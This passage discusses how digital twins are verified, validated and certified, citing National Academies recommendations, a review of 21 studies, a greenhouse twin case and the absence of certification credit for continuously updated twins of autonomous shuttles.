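The National Academies conclude that verification, validation and uncertainty quantification have to continue for as long as a twin is in use, and adapt when the physical system, the model, the data or the decision changes. Developers should build these activities into a twin from the start, and each prediction should come with a level of confidence. The formal recommendations are for US federal agencies, which should make this work an integral part of new research programmes on twins and assess what is needed to maintain the data, sensors, software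 and models.

This is a research agenda and gives approval authorities no rule for how much a model may change before it needs new tests. The committee says continual validation and prediction outside the tested conditions still need research. Many people it heard from thought publicity about digital twins had outrun the evidence of success.

Reviews of practice support that impression. In *The Composition of Digital Twins for Systems-of-Systems*, Khedr and Fitzgerald (2025) reviewed 21 studies from 2022 to 2024, selected from 390 records, that combined digital twins and checked the result. Simulation and other semi-formal methods dominated, mathematical proof was rare, and there was no standard framework for verifying and validating twins. Nine studies concerned manufacturing, so the review is only indirect evidence about vehicles. But checking a twin mainly in simulation is a weakness in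 any field, because it can't reveal how the twin differs from its physical counterpart.

Live data also make proof harder. Khedr and colleagues modelled a greenhouse in which each plant pot has a twin that recommends when to water it. Their tools generated 49 statements to prove about the main pot model, but nearly half went unchecked because they depended on values that arrive only while the system is running. The researchers did not try to verify the linked twins as a whole, where an error in one can spread to others. A fleet of shuttles whose twins share one map of road grip would have the same problem.

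### Certification credit so far

Neither Keane and colleagues nor Pepper and colleagues report that any authority has granted certification credit to a continuously updated twin. According to Keane and colleagues, EASA guidance and a US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap treat real-time learning as incompatible with current certification processes. Keane and colleagues suggest that a developer might measure a twin's recent errors and extrapolate them to the near future, but the developer would then have to justify the extrapolation as well.

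An authority could still give credit to a frozen version of a twin, because it can assess that version as an ordinary simulation. The shuttle's developer could submit one with its track runs, and use the updated copy to decide when the submitted version has become too old to rely on.
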